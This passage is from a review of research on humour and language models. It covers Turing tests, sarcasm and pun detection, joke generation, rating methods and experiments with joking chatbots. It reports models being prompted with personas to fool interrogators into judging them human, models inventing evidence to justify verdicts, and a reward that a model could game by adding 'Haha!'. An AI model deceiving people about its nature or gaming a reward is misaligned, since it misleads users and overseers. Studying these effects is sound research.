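In McCoy and Ullman's one-word version of the game, 936 people were asked to imagine that they and a smart robot were in front of a judge who could not see them. Each would give one word from an English dictionary, and the one the judge took for the robot would die. The most common answer was "love", from 134 people, followed by "compassion", "human" and "please". Independent raters judged that 40 per cent of participants chose words about experience and only 7 per cent chose words about agency.

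The researchers sorted the words into ten groups by meaning and took the most common word from each. They showed each of 2,084 other people one pair of these ten words and asked which word came from the human. "Love" did well, but "poop" did best. "Human", although it was the third most common answer, did badly, perhaps because judges thought a robot would choose something so obvious. Apart from "love", how often contestants chose a word had little to do with how well it convinced judges.

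McCoy and Ullman suggest that "poop" worked because it produces an emotion, amusement, whereas a word like "compassion" only refers to one. That fits the idea that being funny is more persuasive than talking about humour. But "poop" is also taboo and names a bodily function, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

Their mathematical model of the judge is useful for any clue, including a joke. They define the strength of a word *w* as

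strength(*w*) = P(*w* | human) / P(*w* | robot),

which is the probability that a human would say it divided by the probability that a robot would. An ideal judge compares the strengths of the two words and picks the speaker of the stronger one. So it isn't enough for a word to be typical of humans. It also has to be something that a robot is unlikely to say.

No robot took part in the experiment, so the judges could rely only on their beliefs about what a robot would say. If those beliefs are out of date, a clue that judges find convincing can be useless for telling humans from robots.

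### Turing tests with language models

Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a public online test. Each interrogator chatted for up to five minutes with one "witness", either a person or a program. Across 4,730 games, interrogators judged people to be human 66 per cent of the time. They judged the best version of GPT-4 to be human 49.7 per cent of the time, ELIZA 22 per cent and the best version of GPT-3.5 20 per cent.

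The versions differed mainly in their written instructions. The most successful set told GPT-4 that it was young and "kind of sassy", that it might make fun of the interrogator, and that it had "a pretty unique sense of humor". It also told GPT-4 to type mostly in lower case, misspell words, be brief and never seem to be forcing its personality. It is impossible to say how much the humour contributed, and Jones and Bergen found it hard to tell which parts of a prompt made it work. A variant that asked for fewer spelling mistakes got 35 per cent, though over just 57 games, and the worst set of instructions for GPT-4 got 6 per cent.

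Interrogators based their decisions mainly on linguistic style (35 per cent) and on social and emotional traits (27 per cent). Humour falls in the second category, and interrogators often mentioned it when they judged a witness to be human, whether the witness was a person or a model. In a follow-up, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), style accounted for 43 per cent of reasons and social and emotional factors for 24 per cent. The most common reasons for deciding that a witness was an AI included a forced persona, too much informality and a lack of personality. Joking can therefore count against a witness if it seems forced.

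ELIZA's result is a reason for caution about what these tests measure. It beat every version of GPT-3.5, partly because some interrogators thought it was "too bad" to be a current AI. It also lacked the wordiness and helpfulness that people had come to expect from chatbots. A joke might similarly make an agent seem human because a dutiful assistant would not write one, rather than because it persuades anyone that the speaker has a mind.

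Jones and Bergen later ran a test closer to Turing's original, in which the interrogator talked to a person and a program at the same time. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of games when it had instructions to adopt a persona. These interrogators did worse than chance, so the clues they relied on must have misled them.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finland in May 2026. They expected it to do worse in Finnish, which has less training data than English and an everyday spoken form that differs markedly from the written one. They also worried that a model's results partly reflect elaborate instructions written by researchers, so they had the model write its own. Its instructions were to be brief and sometimes unsure, to avoid lists and constant friendly agreement, and to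 occasionally "use light humour or sarcasm".

Thirty-six people each questioned a person and the model and compared their answers. At the end, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen summarise such results with an identification ratio:

(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided).

A score of 1 means every judgement was correct, and 0 means the judgements were no better than chance. The final judgements scored 0.03, and the researchers concluded that the model had passed.

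That definition of passing is generous, because a model passes if the researchers find no difference, and small experiments often miss real differences. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer to match, which removed a clue that had helped the raters in Mainz. Still, the judges plainly did not do well, and some of the clues they used failed them.

| What judges relied on | Share of judgements | Identification ratio |
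|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes | 41% | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang and grammar | 33% | −0.35 |
| Known limits and habits of language models | 14% | 0.29 |
| Physical presence in the world | 8% | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 5% | −0.11 |

People cited colloquial language in 23 of these judgements, always as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times, for an average score of −0.57.

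People do better with speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test with spoken dialogue, human judges were right 73 per cent of the time, while nine AI judges averaged 45 per cent. Speech carries extra clues, such as timing and intonation, which also matter for telling a joke.

Verdicts depend on the judge as well as the witness. Lortie and Guitton (2011), in *Judgment of the Humanness of an Interlocutor*, studied nine people whom at least one Loebner Prize judge had mistaken for a machine. Judges made this mistake in 16 of their 57 conversations. The nine people showed much the same range of emotion, compliments and aggression whether they were judged human or machine, but judges were more aggressive towards those they took for machines. A suspicious judge may be less inclined to joke, and so may never give the witness a chance to be funny.

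Also, none of these tests covers the usual situation, in which users know they are talking to software. Users may find an agent warm, or cold and rude, whether or not it can pass a Turing test.

### Is humour a reliable clue?

Under McCoy and Ullman's ratio, a joke is evidence of a human only if people are more likely to make one than the machine in question. Suppose that people joke in 30 of every 100 short chats and a standard customer service bot does so in 10. A person is then three times as likely as the bot to joke, so the judge should give a joke some weight. If the machine has instructions to be funny and jokes in 40 of every 100 chats, the same joke becomes slight evidence of a machine.

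Judges in a Turing test are nearly always in the latter position, or close to it, because the people running the test want the machine to pass. The successful instructions for GPT-4 asked for humour, and ChatGPT 5.2 came up with it unprompted. AI judges also treat humour as a sign of a human. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), one AI judge's explanation of its approach included the expectation that humans handle jokes and odd questions "smoothly or with humor", while an AI might be confused. None of the tests measured how often judges were right when they cited humour. The Finnish result for slang suggests that they would do badly, since slang and humour are both styles that a model can adopt on request.

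The evidence better supports testing a witness's humour than treating a joke it volunteers as a sign that it is human. In the 2023 test, verdicts were among the most accurate in games where interrogators tested humour. But interrogators who think of doing this may be better judges in other ways. The method also depends on models being bad at humour, and they are better at it than they were.

Judges may learn more from how a witness uses humour than from whether it does. In the experiment by Wellyanto and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro imitated a man, and his friends were the judges. The researchers gave the model his personality scores, a short autobiography and extracts from ten years of his messages. The friends picked the real man over the model in 13 of 20 games, too few to rule out luck. When they explained their choices, several described a style that was right but overdone. The model used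 "Yo bruh" three times in the same format and kept putting a laughing emoji next to a sweating one. Another friend called the witness incompetent and became suspicious when it didn't retort, because the real man "would've pushed back".

Noticing such clues requires knowing the person, because a stranger can't tell that somebody is joking more than usual or has ignored an insult he would normally answer.

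## How well language models detect and produce humour and irony

Language models now handle some aspects of humour well and others badly. Some models catch nearly every sarcastic remark in a test and explain most cartoon captions correctly, and strangers often prefer a model's jokes to an ordinary person's. But models also report puns that aren't there, and they repeat themselves.

### How a sarcasm test works

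To build a sarcasm test, researchers collect remarks, label each one "sarcastic" or "not sarcastic", hide the labels from the model and count how often its answers match them. The remarks usually come from tweets, political arguments on Reddit or television dialogue. The instructions can be very short. *Small Wins Big* (2026), which covers text that mixes Hindi and English, asked each model for a single label with no explanation.

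A model's score on irony detection depends on where the labels came from. Some collections record what the author intended, for example by using tweets that their writers tagged as sarcastic. Others record what readers perceived, usually by majority vote, which can differ from what the author intended. *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (Loakman, Maladry and Lin, 2023) gives "Thank you so much for buying me a Ferrari!" as an example of sincere gratitude, assuming no further context. If the present was a toy car, the same words are probably sarcastic. Readers also differ from each other. The paper cites one study in which older people had more trouble perceiving intended sarcasm, and another in which perceptions of irony varied with generation and nationality, even among speakers of the same language.

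Whether to label irony by what the writer meant or by what readers perceive depends on the purpose. A support desk needs to know what a customer meant, even if most readers would miss it. A company checking whether its own chatbot might sound sarcastic needs to know what readers perceive. When a model's answer doesn't match a label, the model may have misclassified the remark, or its answer may only differ from the labellers' interpretation. A single score doesn't distinguish these cases.

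It also matters how rare sarcasm is. Suppose a company receives 10,000 messages, 2 per cent of them are sarcastic, and its detector correctly classifies 90 per cent of both sarcastic and sincere messages.

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| 200 sarcastic messages | 180 | 20 |
| 9,800 sincere messages | 980 | 8,820 |

Recall is the share of sarcastic messages that the detector catches, here 90 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are sarcastic, here 180 out of 1,160, or about 16 per cent. The detector classifies about 90 per cent of all messages correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify about 98 per cent correctly. To raise precision to 65 per cent without losing recall, the company would have to cut the error rate on sincere messages from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

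Researchers often combine precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) into one number,

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

which is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the average of this score for the sarcastic and the sincere messages. For the detector above it is about 0.61. On a test with equal numbers of sarcastic and sincere messages, the same detector would score 0.90. Many tests are roughly balanced in this way, so a good score on one of them says little about how many false alarms the detector would raise in an ordinary inbox.

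### From ironic stories to sarcastic posts

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that models could handle irony. It compared models with 50 people on stories containing either an ironic remark or a literal one. GPT-4, tested in April 2023, did better than the people. GPT-3.5 recognised all the literal remarks but missed some of the ironic ones, so it did worse than the people. LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, made mistakes on both kinds. The models had probably not memorised the answers, since the irony stories, unlike the other tests in the study, were not publicly available.

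Real posts were harder. In *SarcasmBench*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested eleven large language models on six collections of sarcastic remarks. The models did worse than smaller language models trained specifically on labelled sarcasm. In *RAM-SD*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) report similar figures for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on four collections.

| Method | Average macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|
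| GPT-4o, asked directly | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o, told to look for contradictions | 70.7 |
| RoBERTa, a smaller model trained on each collection | 70.4 |
| RAM-SD, several GPT-4o agents with different tasks | 77.7 |

In RAM-SD, one copy of GPT-4o reads the remark with six labelled examples and chooses a plan. Other copies then examine aspects of the remark, such as its literal meaning, its exaggeration and the background knowledge it requires, and a final copy decides. The labelled examples account for less than three points of the score, so most of the improvement over a direct question seems to come from dividing up the work. General reasoning hurt performance, which suggests that a model needs instructions on what to reason about.

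Missing context may explain part of the gap between these scores and GPT-4's success with stories. A story describes the situation, but readers of a tweet often have to guess it. Missing context can't explain the whole gap, though, because GPT-4o did no better on the one collection that included the preceding dialogue.

Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, show why guessing the situation matters. Their system uses a language model to rate how positive a remark *u* is when taken literally, *M*(*u*), from −1 to 1. It then has the model guess what situation would prompt the remark and rate how people would normally feel about that situation, *E*(*u*). The remark is a candidate for sarcasm if

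sign(*M*(*u*)) ≠ sign(*E*(*u*)),

with values very close to zero counted as neutral. When Anna says "Lovely weather" in a storm, *M* might be 0.9 and *E* might be −0.7. The mismatch would also arise if Anna were lying or hadn't looked outside, so the system adds a separate score for whether the speaker seems to intend sarcasm. However, it has to infer the situation from the remark itself. Given only the words "Lovely weather", the natural guess is sunshine, and the mismatch disappears.

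Some newer models score almost perfectly on at least one test. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) includes a set of posts with sarcasm that is hard to spot. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught all of them and GPT-5 Mini caught 99 per cent, but GPT-4o-mini caught only 26 per cent and GPT-5 Nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, caught 5 per cent. Gemini also did almost perfectly on the ordinary posts, so it probably didn't succeed by calling everything sarcastic. Because the results vary so much, a claim about whether language models can detect sarcasm means little unless it names the model. The differences also matter commercially, because companies often choose the smallest and cheapest models to process large numbers of messages.

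### Sarcasm in speech and video

Speakers often signal sarcasm through their voice or face. If someone says "Oh, that's just great" in a flat voice while rolling her eyes, a transcript loses both clues. In *SarcasmReasoner*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a small model that accepts text, sound and video on English clips and on Chinese stand-up comedy. Without special training, it scored about 55 per cent macro-F1 in English and 52 per cent in Chinese. Both collections are balanced, so guessing would score about 50.

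They then trained the model in three stages:

1. A larger model analysed each clip eight times, listing evidence from the words, voice and picture before giving a verdict.
2. The small model learned from the analyses that had reached the right verdict. Meanwhile, a separate model learned to judge whether the listed evidence was really in the clip.
3. The small model practised on more clips and received rewards for correct verdicts, complete answers and genuine evidence.

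After training, the model scored 72 per cent in English and 77 per cent in Chinese, outperforming its larger teacher model. Li and colleagues added the reward for genuine evidence because models can reach a correct verdict and then justify it by citing a mocking tone or an eye roll that isn't in the clip.

False alarms are a serious problem with puns that combine a picture and text. *I See What You Did There* (2026) tested models on real puns and similar non-puns, using instructions that favoured the answer "pun". When the puns were based on sound, GPT-5.1 caught 93 per cent of them but also wrongly accepted 62 per cent of the non-puns. A version of Claude caught 97 per cent and wrongly accepted 87 per cent. When the instructions favoured the opposite answer, GPT-5.1 still caught 91 per cent, but its false-alarm rate fell to 42 per cent. A developer can cut false alarms considerably by rewording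 the question, but not enough for a feature that runs on every message. At a rate of 42 per cent, the 9,800 sincere messages in the earlier example would produce about 4,100 false alarms.

### Correct labels and correct explanations

A model can label a joke correctly for the wrong reason, so some tests also require an explanation. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) set three tasks based on the *New Yorker* magazine's cartoon caption contest: matching a caption to its cartoon, picking the better of two captions, and explaining the joke. Explaining the joke is closer to a test of comprehension than picking the better caption, which partly measures whether a model shares the audience's taste.

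*Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models explain humour, using written descriptions of about 300 cartoons and their captions. In one, a politician tells an audience of forest animals, "As a weasel, I need your vote." A correct explanation has to mention that people insult politicians by calling them weasels, and that the caption also uses the word literally. GPT-4o checked the answers for the required points. OpenAI's o3 included 87.5 per cent of them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 included about 80 per cent. On a harder subset, which required more steps or more obscure knowledge, no model scored above 60 per cent.

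Narad and colleagues treat these scores as upper bounds because GPT-4o gave credit for 15 per cent of the points that were missing and denied it for only about 7 per cent of those that were present. This seems to be wrong for the best models. Their explanations usually contain the right point, so GPT-4o would wrongly deny credit more often than it wrongly gave it, even with the lower error rate. If those error rates apply to o3, its true score is about 92 per cent.

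Models that explained cartoons well also tended to do well on tests of science and abstract puzzles. Training on mathematics and science problems alone also improved the explanations. The study's models date from 2025 or earlier, and later models would probably score higher because they reason much better. But giving a model more time to reason did not always help, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got worse when it was given more than the minimum.

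Results are weaker for what *Drivel-ology* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) calls "nonsense with depth". One example is "I deeply admire Che Guevara's anti-capitalist spirit, so I bought all his merchandise." The remark mocks people whose activism is only for show, but a reader who doesn't know who Guevara was would miss the point. Wang and colleagues collected more than 1,200 such remarks in six languages and tested models on several tasks. DeepSeek V3, the best overall, correctly separated these remarks from ordinary sentences and pure nonsense 82 per cent of the time, and chose the right interpretation from five options 87 per cent of the time. When it had to write the interpretation itself, another AI model rated its answers 3.6 out of 5 on average.

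Adding the option "none of the above" cut its accuracy on the multiple-choice task from 87 to 15.5 per cent. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fell to under 2 per cent, which is far below random guessing, so it must have had a systematic tendency to choose the wrong kind of answer. The result may therefore reveal more about how models handle "none of the above" than about how they handle irony. Within one family of models, accuracy on this version rose from 6 per cent for the smallest to 46 per cent for the largest. Wang and colleagues could not afford to test GPT-5, so their results describe small or older models.

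Puns provide the clearest evidence that a model's correct label can be misleading. In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) were concerned that models had learned only what puns usually look like. They altered existing puns so that the wording stayed familiar but the double meaning disappeared. In one, they replaced "attention", on which the joke depended, with "ukulele". The models often still reported a pun.

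Zangari and Marcuzzo also wrote or collected 128 new puns and paired each with a version that wasn't a pun. GPT-4o's best F1 score was 93 per cent on an older, widely used collection and 87 per cent on the new one. RoBERTa, trained on the older collection, fell from 92.5 to 64 per cent. One reason is that many jokes in the older collection share a template, such as "Old ... never die", which a small model can learn to recognise without connecting a pun's two meanings. This casts some doubt on the sarcasm results too, because the small models that beat GPT-4o there had trained on material from the same collections as the test.

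Sound is a further difficulty, since a text model learns from spelling. Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PunGraph*, asked a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to name the word behind each pun, as "job" lies behind "jab". They measured how close its answers were in sound:

similarity = 1 − (sounds that must change) / (sounds in the longer word).

"Jab" and "job" differ in one of three sounds, so their similarity is 0.67. Many of the model's wrong answers scored below 0.6, so it often suggested a word that fitted the topic but didn't sound similar enough. Su and colleagues improved small models' results by looking up similar-sounding words in a pronunciation dictionary and having the models choose among them.

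### How models make jokes, and why they repeat them

Developers can simply ask a language model for a joke, or they can describe a comic persona, provide examples or break the work into steps. Witscript, for instance, has a language model carry out joke-writing procedures designed by a professional comedy writer. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning works less well. According to *HumorGen* (2026), it often produces text that is coherent but not funny, because humour depends on unexpected connections. Some researchers have therefore trained models to make "leaps" between distant ideas.

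A model's basic training is an obstacle to original humour because it favours the words that usually come next, while a new punch line has to be surprising. The punch line of an old joke is easy to predict from the set-up because the whole joke appears many times in the training data. A model that simply continues with likely words will therefore tend to tell jokes that are already popular.

In 2023, Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT and found that about 90 per cent of them repeated the same 25. One was about the scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field. If those 25 were all equally likely, someone who asked for a joke in ten separate chats would have had about an 80 per cent chance of getting at least one joke twice.

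Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse. According to *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), they first noticed it in language models after developers began training them further to be helpful assistants. Part of this training rewards the answers people prefer, and because people tend to prefer familiar text, it pushes the model towards typical answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study which found that most of the narrowing happened at this preference stage. Answers had stayed varied after training on sample conversations, but after preference training, between 40 and 79 per cent of the questions in one test produced only one answer, worded in different ways.

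Models can still produce some of the missing variety. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) covers about 1.1 million poems by 16 models. The models often wrote repetitive poems, but a large enough sample also contained novel ones, and unusual requests produced more variety. This probably applies to jokes too, although a new joke, unlike a new poem, has to surprise someone to succeed.

Newer models than the one Jentzsch and Kersting tested still write repetitive jokes. In *Persona Generators* (2026), ordinary instructions led to clusters of jokes about skeletons, atoms and a snail that walks into a car dealership. Asking the model to write in the voices of many different characters produced jokes on more subjects. For a chatbot that somebody uses daily, developers could also keep a record of past jokes and tell the model to avoid them. That would prevent exact repeats, but the model could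 still tell a long run of jokes with the same structure.

### Are the jokes any good?

Repetition does little harm in most comparisons of joke quality, because each rater sees only a few jokes. In *Think you're funny?*, Gersema (2024) describes one such comparison by Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz. ChatGPT 3.5 and 105 people invented funny meanings for acronyms, completed phrases such as "A lesser known room in the White House", and wrote insults for a friend who sings badly. Other people then rated the jokes without knowing who had written them. Nearly 70 per cent found ChatGPT's jokes funnier overall, and a little over 25 per cent preferred those by people.

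Those writers were ordinary people producing jokes on request, so beating them is a modest achievement. Gorenz and Schwarz also showed ChatGPT headlines from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, and had it write new ones in the same style. On average, 200 raters found the new headlines as funny as the originals. Matching professional writers is harder, though ChatGPT had their headlines to imitate.

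*One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (2025), by Zhikun Wu, Thomas Weber and Florian Müller, compared captions for popular internet memes written by people alone, by people working with a language model, and by the model alone. The model's memes had the best average ratings for humour, creativity and how much people wanted to share them. But among the top memes, the funniest were by people working alone, while people working with the model did best on creativity and shareability. This would happen if the model's captions were nearly all fairly good, while people's ranged from very bad to excellent.

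For a chatbot, the average quality of its jokes matters most because nobody filters them before the user sees them, whereas a comedian or an advertising agency can write fifty jokes and keep the best one. The distinction between average and best also applies to the people in these studies. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards High-Level Semantic Intelligence* that a fairly small group of experts has the more advanced abilities in humour and storytelling, so comparing a model with a random sample of people reveals little about how it compares with a good comedian.

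A developer could try to imitate the comedian by generating fifty jokes and keeping the funniest, but this requires a reliable way to identify it.

### Who decides what is funny

Even professional comedy writers disagree about what is funny. *JEST*, a 2026 study by Toplyn and Amir, asked seven television joke writers to rate 80 short texts from 0 (not funny) to 3 (very funny). The strictest writer's average was 0.35 and the most generous writer's was 1.74. All seven gave the same rating to only 20 per cent of the texts. One text that earned top marks from the more generous writers begins with the claim that couples who laugh together stay together, then makes an exception for laughter caused by one of them falling off a roof. The AI system Witscript wrote that punch line, so AI can sometimes produce a joke that some professionals expect to get a real laugh.

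Toplyn and Amir based the final scores on only three of the seven writers, those whose ratings were spread most evenly over the scale. These three agreed exactly on 41 per cent of the texts. Leaving out the stricter writers makes the scores more consistent and higher, but partly by removing real disagreement. Toplyn and Amir point out that combining all seven writers' ratings would have lowered the scores overall but kept the texts in much the same order, although some pairs of writers agreed only weakly.

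They also found that a standard language model's ratings agreed substantially with the experts'. This is promising for a system that must choose among its own jokes. But Witscript wrote the responses meant to be funny, while ChatGPT wrote the others under instructions to continue the conversation realistically. A model could therefore agree fairly well with the experts by distinguishing jokes from ordinary remarks, even if it were not good at distinguishing great jokes from weak ones.

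Most studies use less expert raters and give few details about them. Loakman and colleagues found 135 relevant papers on humour, irony and sarcasm from 2018 to 2023, of which 108 were about detection and only 22 about production. They found that few of the production studies reported their human raters' age, nationality or other characteristics, and that many recruited raters through crowdsourcing websites. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a model got higher ratings because it was funnier or because its raters were easier to amuse. A joke about Donald Trump will probably get lower ratings from Republicans, and a pun may baffle someone who speaks English as a second language. Crowd workers may also give the ratings they think researchers want, in the hope of more work.

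Comparing jokes in pairs avoids some of these problems, because a strict rater and a generous one can still agree on which of two jokes is better. *HumorRank* (2026) ranks nine models this way in a tournament judged by AI models. AI judges are cheap enough to compare thousands of jokes, but their weaknesses become serious when developers train a model on their scores, because the model may learn whatever raises the score, whether or not it makes the jokes funnier.

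Larson (2026), in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, trained a model to be good-humoured during office tasks, such as sorting a supply cupboard. His main measure of funniness was the probability that another model, playing the listener, would begin its next reply with laughter. Adding "Haha!" to a reply multiplied this probability by nearly 600 on average. The score also rose if the conversation partner had laughed earlier, regardless of what the trained model wrote. Larson reduced both effects by deleting laughter from the text before scoring it, although some emojis remained.

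He also tried rewarding replies for being surprising but understandable, in line with the incongruity theory. The automatic test passed 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies whose words he had shuffled at random, so it measured whether a reply was surprising but not whether it was understandable.

In the final round of training, the model's overall score rose clearly, but mostly because it stayed on topic and made fewer formatting errors. Its humour score rose by 0.009, short of the 0.015 target Larson had set, and two repeat tests also fell short. No human judged whether the replies were funnier. Still, the experiment shows why it is harder to train a model to joke than to solve equations, where a program can check the answer.

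### Does getting the joke show understanding?

The argument that language models understand humour rests mostly on their explanations, which are harder to guess than labels. A model can't easily guess, for example, that a caption depends on an insult for politicians. Explaining cartoons also seems to draw on general reasoning, since training on mathematics improved it. The better models have also sometimes passed tests of whether they rely on shortcuts.

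Strachan and colleagues tested language models on stories about tactless remarks rather than jokes. In one story, Lisa tells Jill that the curtains are horrible, unaware that Jill has just bought them. GPT-4 often answered that the story left it unclear whether Lisa knew, when the correct answer was that she didn't. LLaMA2-70B got nearly every such question right. The researchers then wrote new versions in which the speaker probably did know, or in which there was no hint either way, and asked whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not. GPT-4's answers changed to suit the story. LLaMA2-70B's answers did not distinguish between the two new versions, so its earlier success probably came from a tendency to answer that the speaker didn't know.

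The argument that language models don't understand humour and irony is based on mistakes we wouldn't expect from a person who got the joke. For example, models have failed to notice that a pun on "attention" stops working when the word is replaced with "ukulele", and have cited an eye roll that never happened as evidence of sarcasm. *Harm or Humor* (2026) cites several studies in which small changes to a joke's wording broke a model's apparent understanding, and concludes that models often rely on memorised patterns.

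These failures are strong evidence that the models tested used familiar forms as a shortcut, but weaker evidence that they did nothing else, because people use shortcuts too. When Strachan and colleagues altered a standard false-belief test in ways that earlier researchers had assumed would not trouble humans, people failed half of the altered versions. Many of the pun failures also come from models of 2024 and early 2025, although GPT-5.1's false alarms show that the problem persisted in a later model.

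Part of the disagreement is about what "understanding" means. If it means working out what a speaker intended and why the words are odd, the best models often understand jokes, though less reliably than their explanations of well-made cartoons suggest. If it also means being amused, none of these tests can show whether models understand jokes. Gorenz argues that ChatGPT's success shows that one can tell a good joke without feeling anything, but he assumes that ChatGPT has no feelings, and the jokes themselves are not evidence either way.

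Strachan and colleagues caution that human-like responses do not imply human-like cognition. All the models they tested passed the standard false-belief test, but GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 scored below people on irony. Success at one task that requires people to infer mental states therefore did not guarantee success at another.

A more informative test would put the same words in two situations, such as "Lovely weather" in a storm and in sunshine, and ask the model whether the speaker is being ironic and why. A model that relied only on the wording would give the same answer both times. Giving people the same test would show which mistakes only models make.

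## Experiments that give a chatbot a sense of humour

Since the 1990s, researchers have tested humour in chatbots by building two versions that differ only in their humour, assigning people to them at random and comparing the responses. The most consistent finding is that teasing tends to make users less satisfied, even when it makes them laugh. Friendly jokes raised satisfaction in some experiments and made no measurable difference in others. Few researchers asked directly whether the joking version seemed more human, and much of the evidence therefore concerns liking, satisfaction and trust.

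### The same jokes from a person and from a computer

In the 1990s, the usual view was that humour in work software would distract people and waste their time. John Morkes, Hadyn Kernal and Clifford Nass tested this view in two experiments published in 1999. *Effects of Humor in Task-Oriented Human-Computer Interaction and Computer-Mediated Communication* (Morkes, 2000) describes two more.

In the first experiment, people worked on a task with a partner they believed was a person in another room. The partner's comments came from a program, and for some people they included jokes. These people liked the partner more, felt more similar to it and joked more themselves. They spent no more time on the task and put in just as much effort. In the second experiment, people knew that the partner was a computer. The jokes had broadly the same effects, but compared with people who thought their partner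 was human, these people showed less amusement, felt less similar to the partner and spent less time on the task. Morkes concluded that humour could make software more likeable without distracting people, but that people do not respond to computers and humans in the same way.

The other two experiments added jokes that people found unfunny. When the partner seemed to be human, most ratings were close to those given without jokes, although people responded less sociably. The results for the computer were generally similar. Bad jokes therefore seem to have done the program fairly little harm, at least within one session.

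Ceha, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Can a Humorous Conversational Agent Enhance Learning Experience and Outcomes?*, summarise the second experiment as showing that a computer's jokes made people less sociable. But those people were less sociable than people with a supposedly human partner, not than people whose computer didn't joke. Ceha and colleagues also describe two studies by Dybala and colleagues that are more relevant to humanlikeness. In the first, a chatbot that made puns in casual conversation seemed more natural and interesting than one that didn't. In the second, people also rated the joking chatbot as more human.

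In *The influence of chatbot humour on consumer evaluations of services*, Shin, Bunosso and Levine (2023) found a larger difference between humans and machines than Morkes had two decades earlier, this time in the machine's favour. Across three experiments, humour made customers more satisfied with the service when a chatbot used it, but not when a human agent did. The likely reason is that chatbots can seem cold and machine-like, which humour can offset, while human agents already seem human. The results supported a chain of effects in which humour made the chatbot seem more human, which made the conversation more interesting, which made customers more satisfied.

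The evidence for such a chain is weaker than the evidence that humour raised satisfaction. Lekaviciute, Auruskeviciene and Reardon (2023), in *Should Your Chatbot Joke?*, used the same kind of analysis, with a single intermediate step. They built a fictional online gift shop whose chatbot opened with either a humorous or a neutral greeting. The humorous greeting raised people's engagement by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of engagement went with 0.94 points more willingness to leave an email address. Multiplying the two gives the estimated effect of humour that passes through engagement:

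0.74 × 0.94 ≈ 0.70 points.

The first number comes from a fair comparison because the experiment assigned greetings at random, but the second is only a correlation. People who like shopping, for example, might be both more engaged and more willing to leave an address, whatever the chatbot wrote. Shin and colleagues' proposed chain has the same problem, and the order of its steps is also uncertain, since an interesting conversation might make a chatbot seem more human.

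Lekaviciute and colleagues also analysed only 103 of the 227 participants. They excluded more than a third of the participants for not following the instruction to ask the chatbot for help with a gift. If the joke affected who followed the instruction, these exclusions could have made the two groups unequal. The researchers asked people how likely they were to leave an address but didn't collect any, so the result concerns what people say they would do.

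### Friendly, teasing and self-mocking jokes

Shin and colleagues also compared two humour styles, affiliative and aggressive. Both could make a conversation with a chatbot more interesting, but affiliative jokes led to higher satisfaction. In *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) compared more styles, using a chatbot that made up its jokes during the conversation.

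Dregger and colleagues' chatbot ran on GPT-4o and recommended films in German after asking about people's favourite genres, actors and directors. They randomly assigned people to five versions and analysed 172 people's answers. Three versions had instructions to use affiliative, aggressive or self-defeating humour, a fourth had instructions to be serious, and the fifth, the control, had no instructions about personality. They left out self-enhancing humour because it is mainly a private way of coping.

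Afterwards, people rated how much of each style they had noticed.

| Version | Affiliative humour noticed | Aggressive humour noticed | Self-defeating humour noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliative | 3.04 | 2.29 | 2.85 |
| Aggressive | 2.87 | 4.00 | 2.64 |
| Self-defeating | 3.47 | 2.25 | 3.49 |
| Serious | 2.00 | 1.91 | 2.24 |
| Control | 2.09 | 1.88 | 2.35 |

People easily recognised the aggressive version but had trouble telling the other two styles apart. The self-defeating version scored higher for affiliative humour than the affiliative version, although the difference could be due to chance. The overlap makes sense, because people who mock themselves are often trying to put others at ease. The result also means that the instructions for affiliative humour produced something rather mild.

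Average satisfaction was 3.68 for the control, 3.69 for the serious version, 3.51 for the affiliative version and 2.77 for the aggressive one. A common way to express the size of such differences is Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the ratings:

*d* = (average with humour − average without) / standard deviation.

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Compared with the control, aggressive humour produced a very large loss (*d* of about −1.1). The loss for affiliative humour was small enough to be due to chance (about −0.2). With just over 30 people in each group, the data for affiliative humour are consistent with anything from a loss of about 0.6 points to a gain of about 0.3. It may have helped a little or hurt somewhat, but a large benefit is unlikely.

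The affiliative version scored higher on social presence than the aggressive one (3.17 against 2.50), but neither differed significantly from the control. On this evidence, friendly humour did not make GPT-4o seem much more like a social being than it already did. Enjoyment of the conversation did not differ significantly between any of the versions.

People who generally anthropomorphise things rated the chatbot as slightly more humorous, whichever version they used. This tendency explained about 3.5 per cent of the variation in humour ratings that remained after accounting for the version. A correlation between finding a chatbot funny and finding it human would therefore not prove that the jokes made it seem human, because some people may be readier to see both qualities in it.

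### Jokes after a mistake

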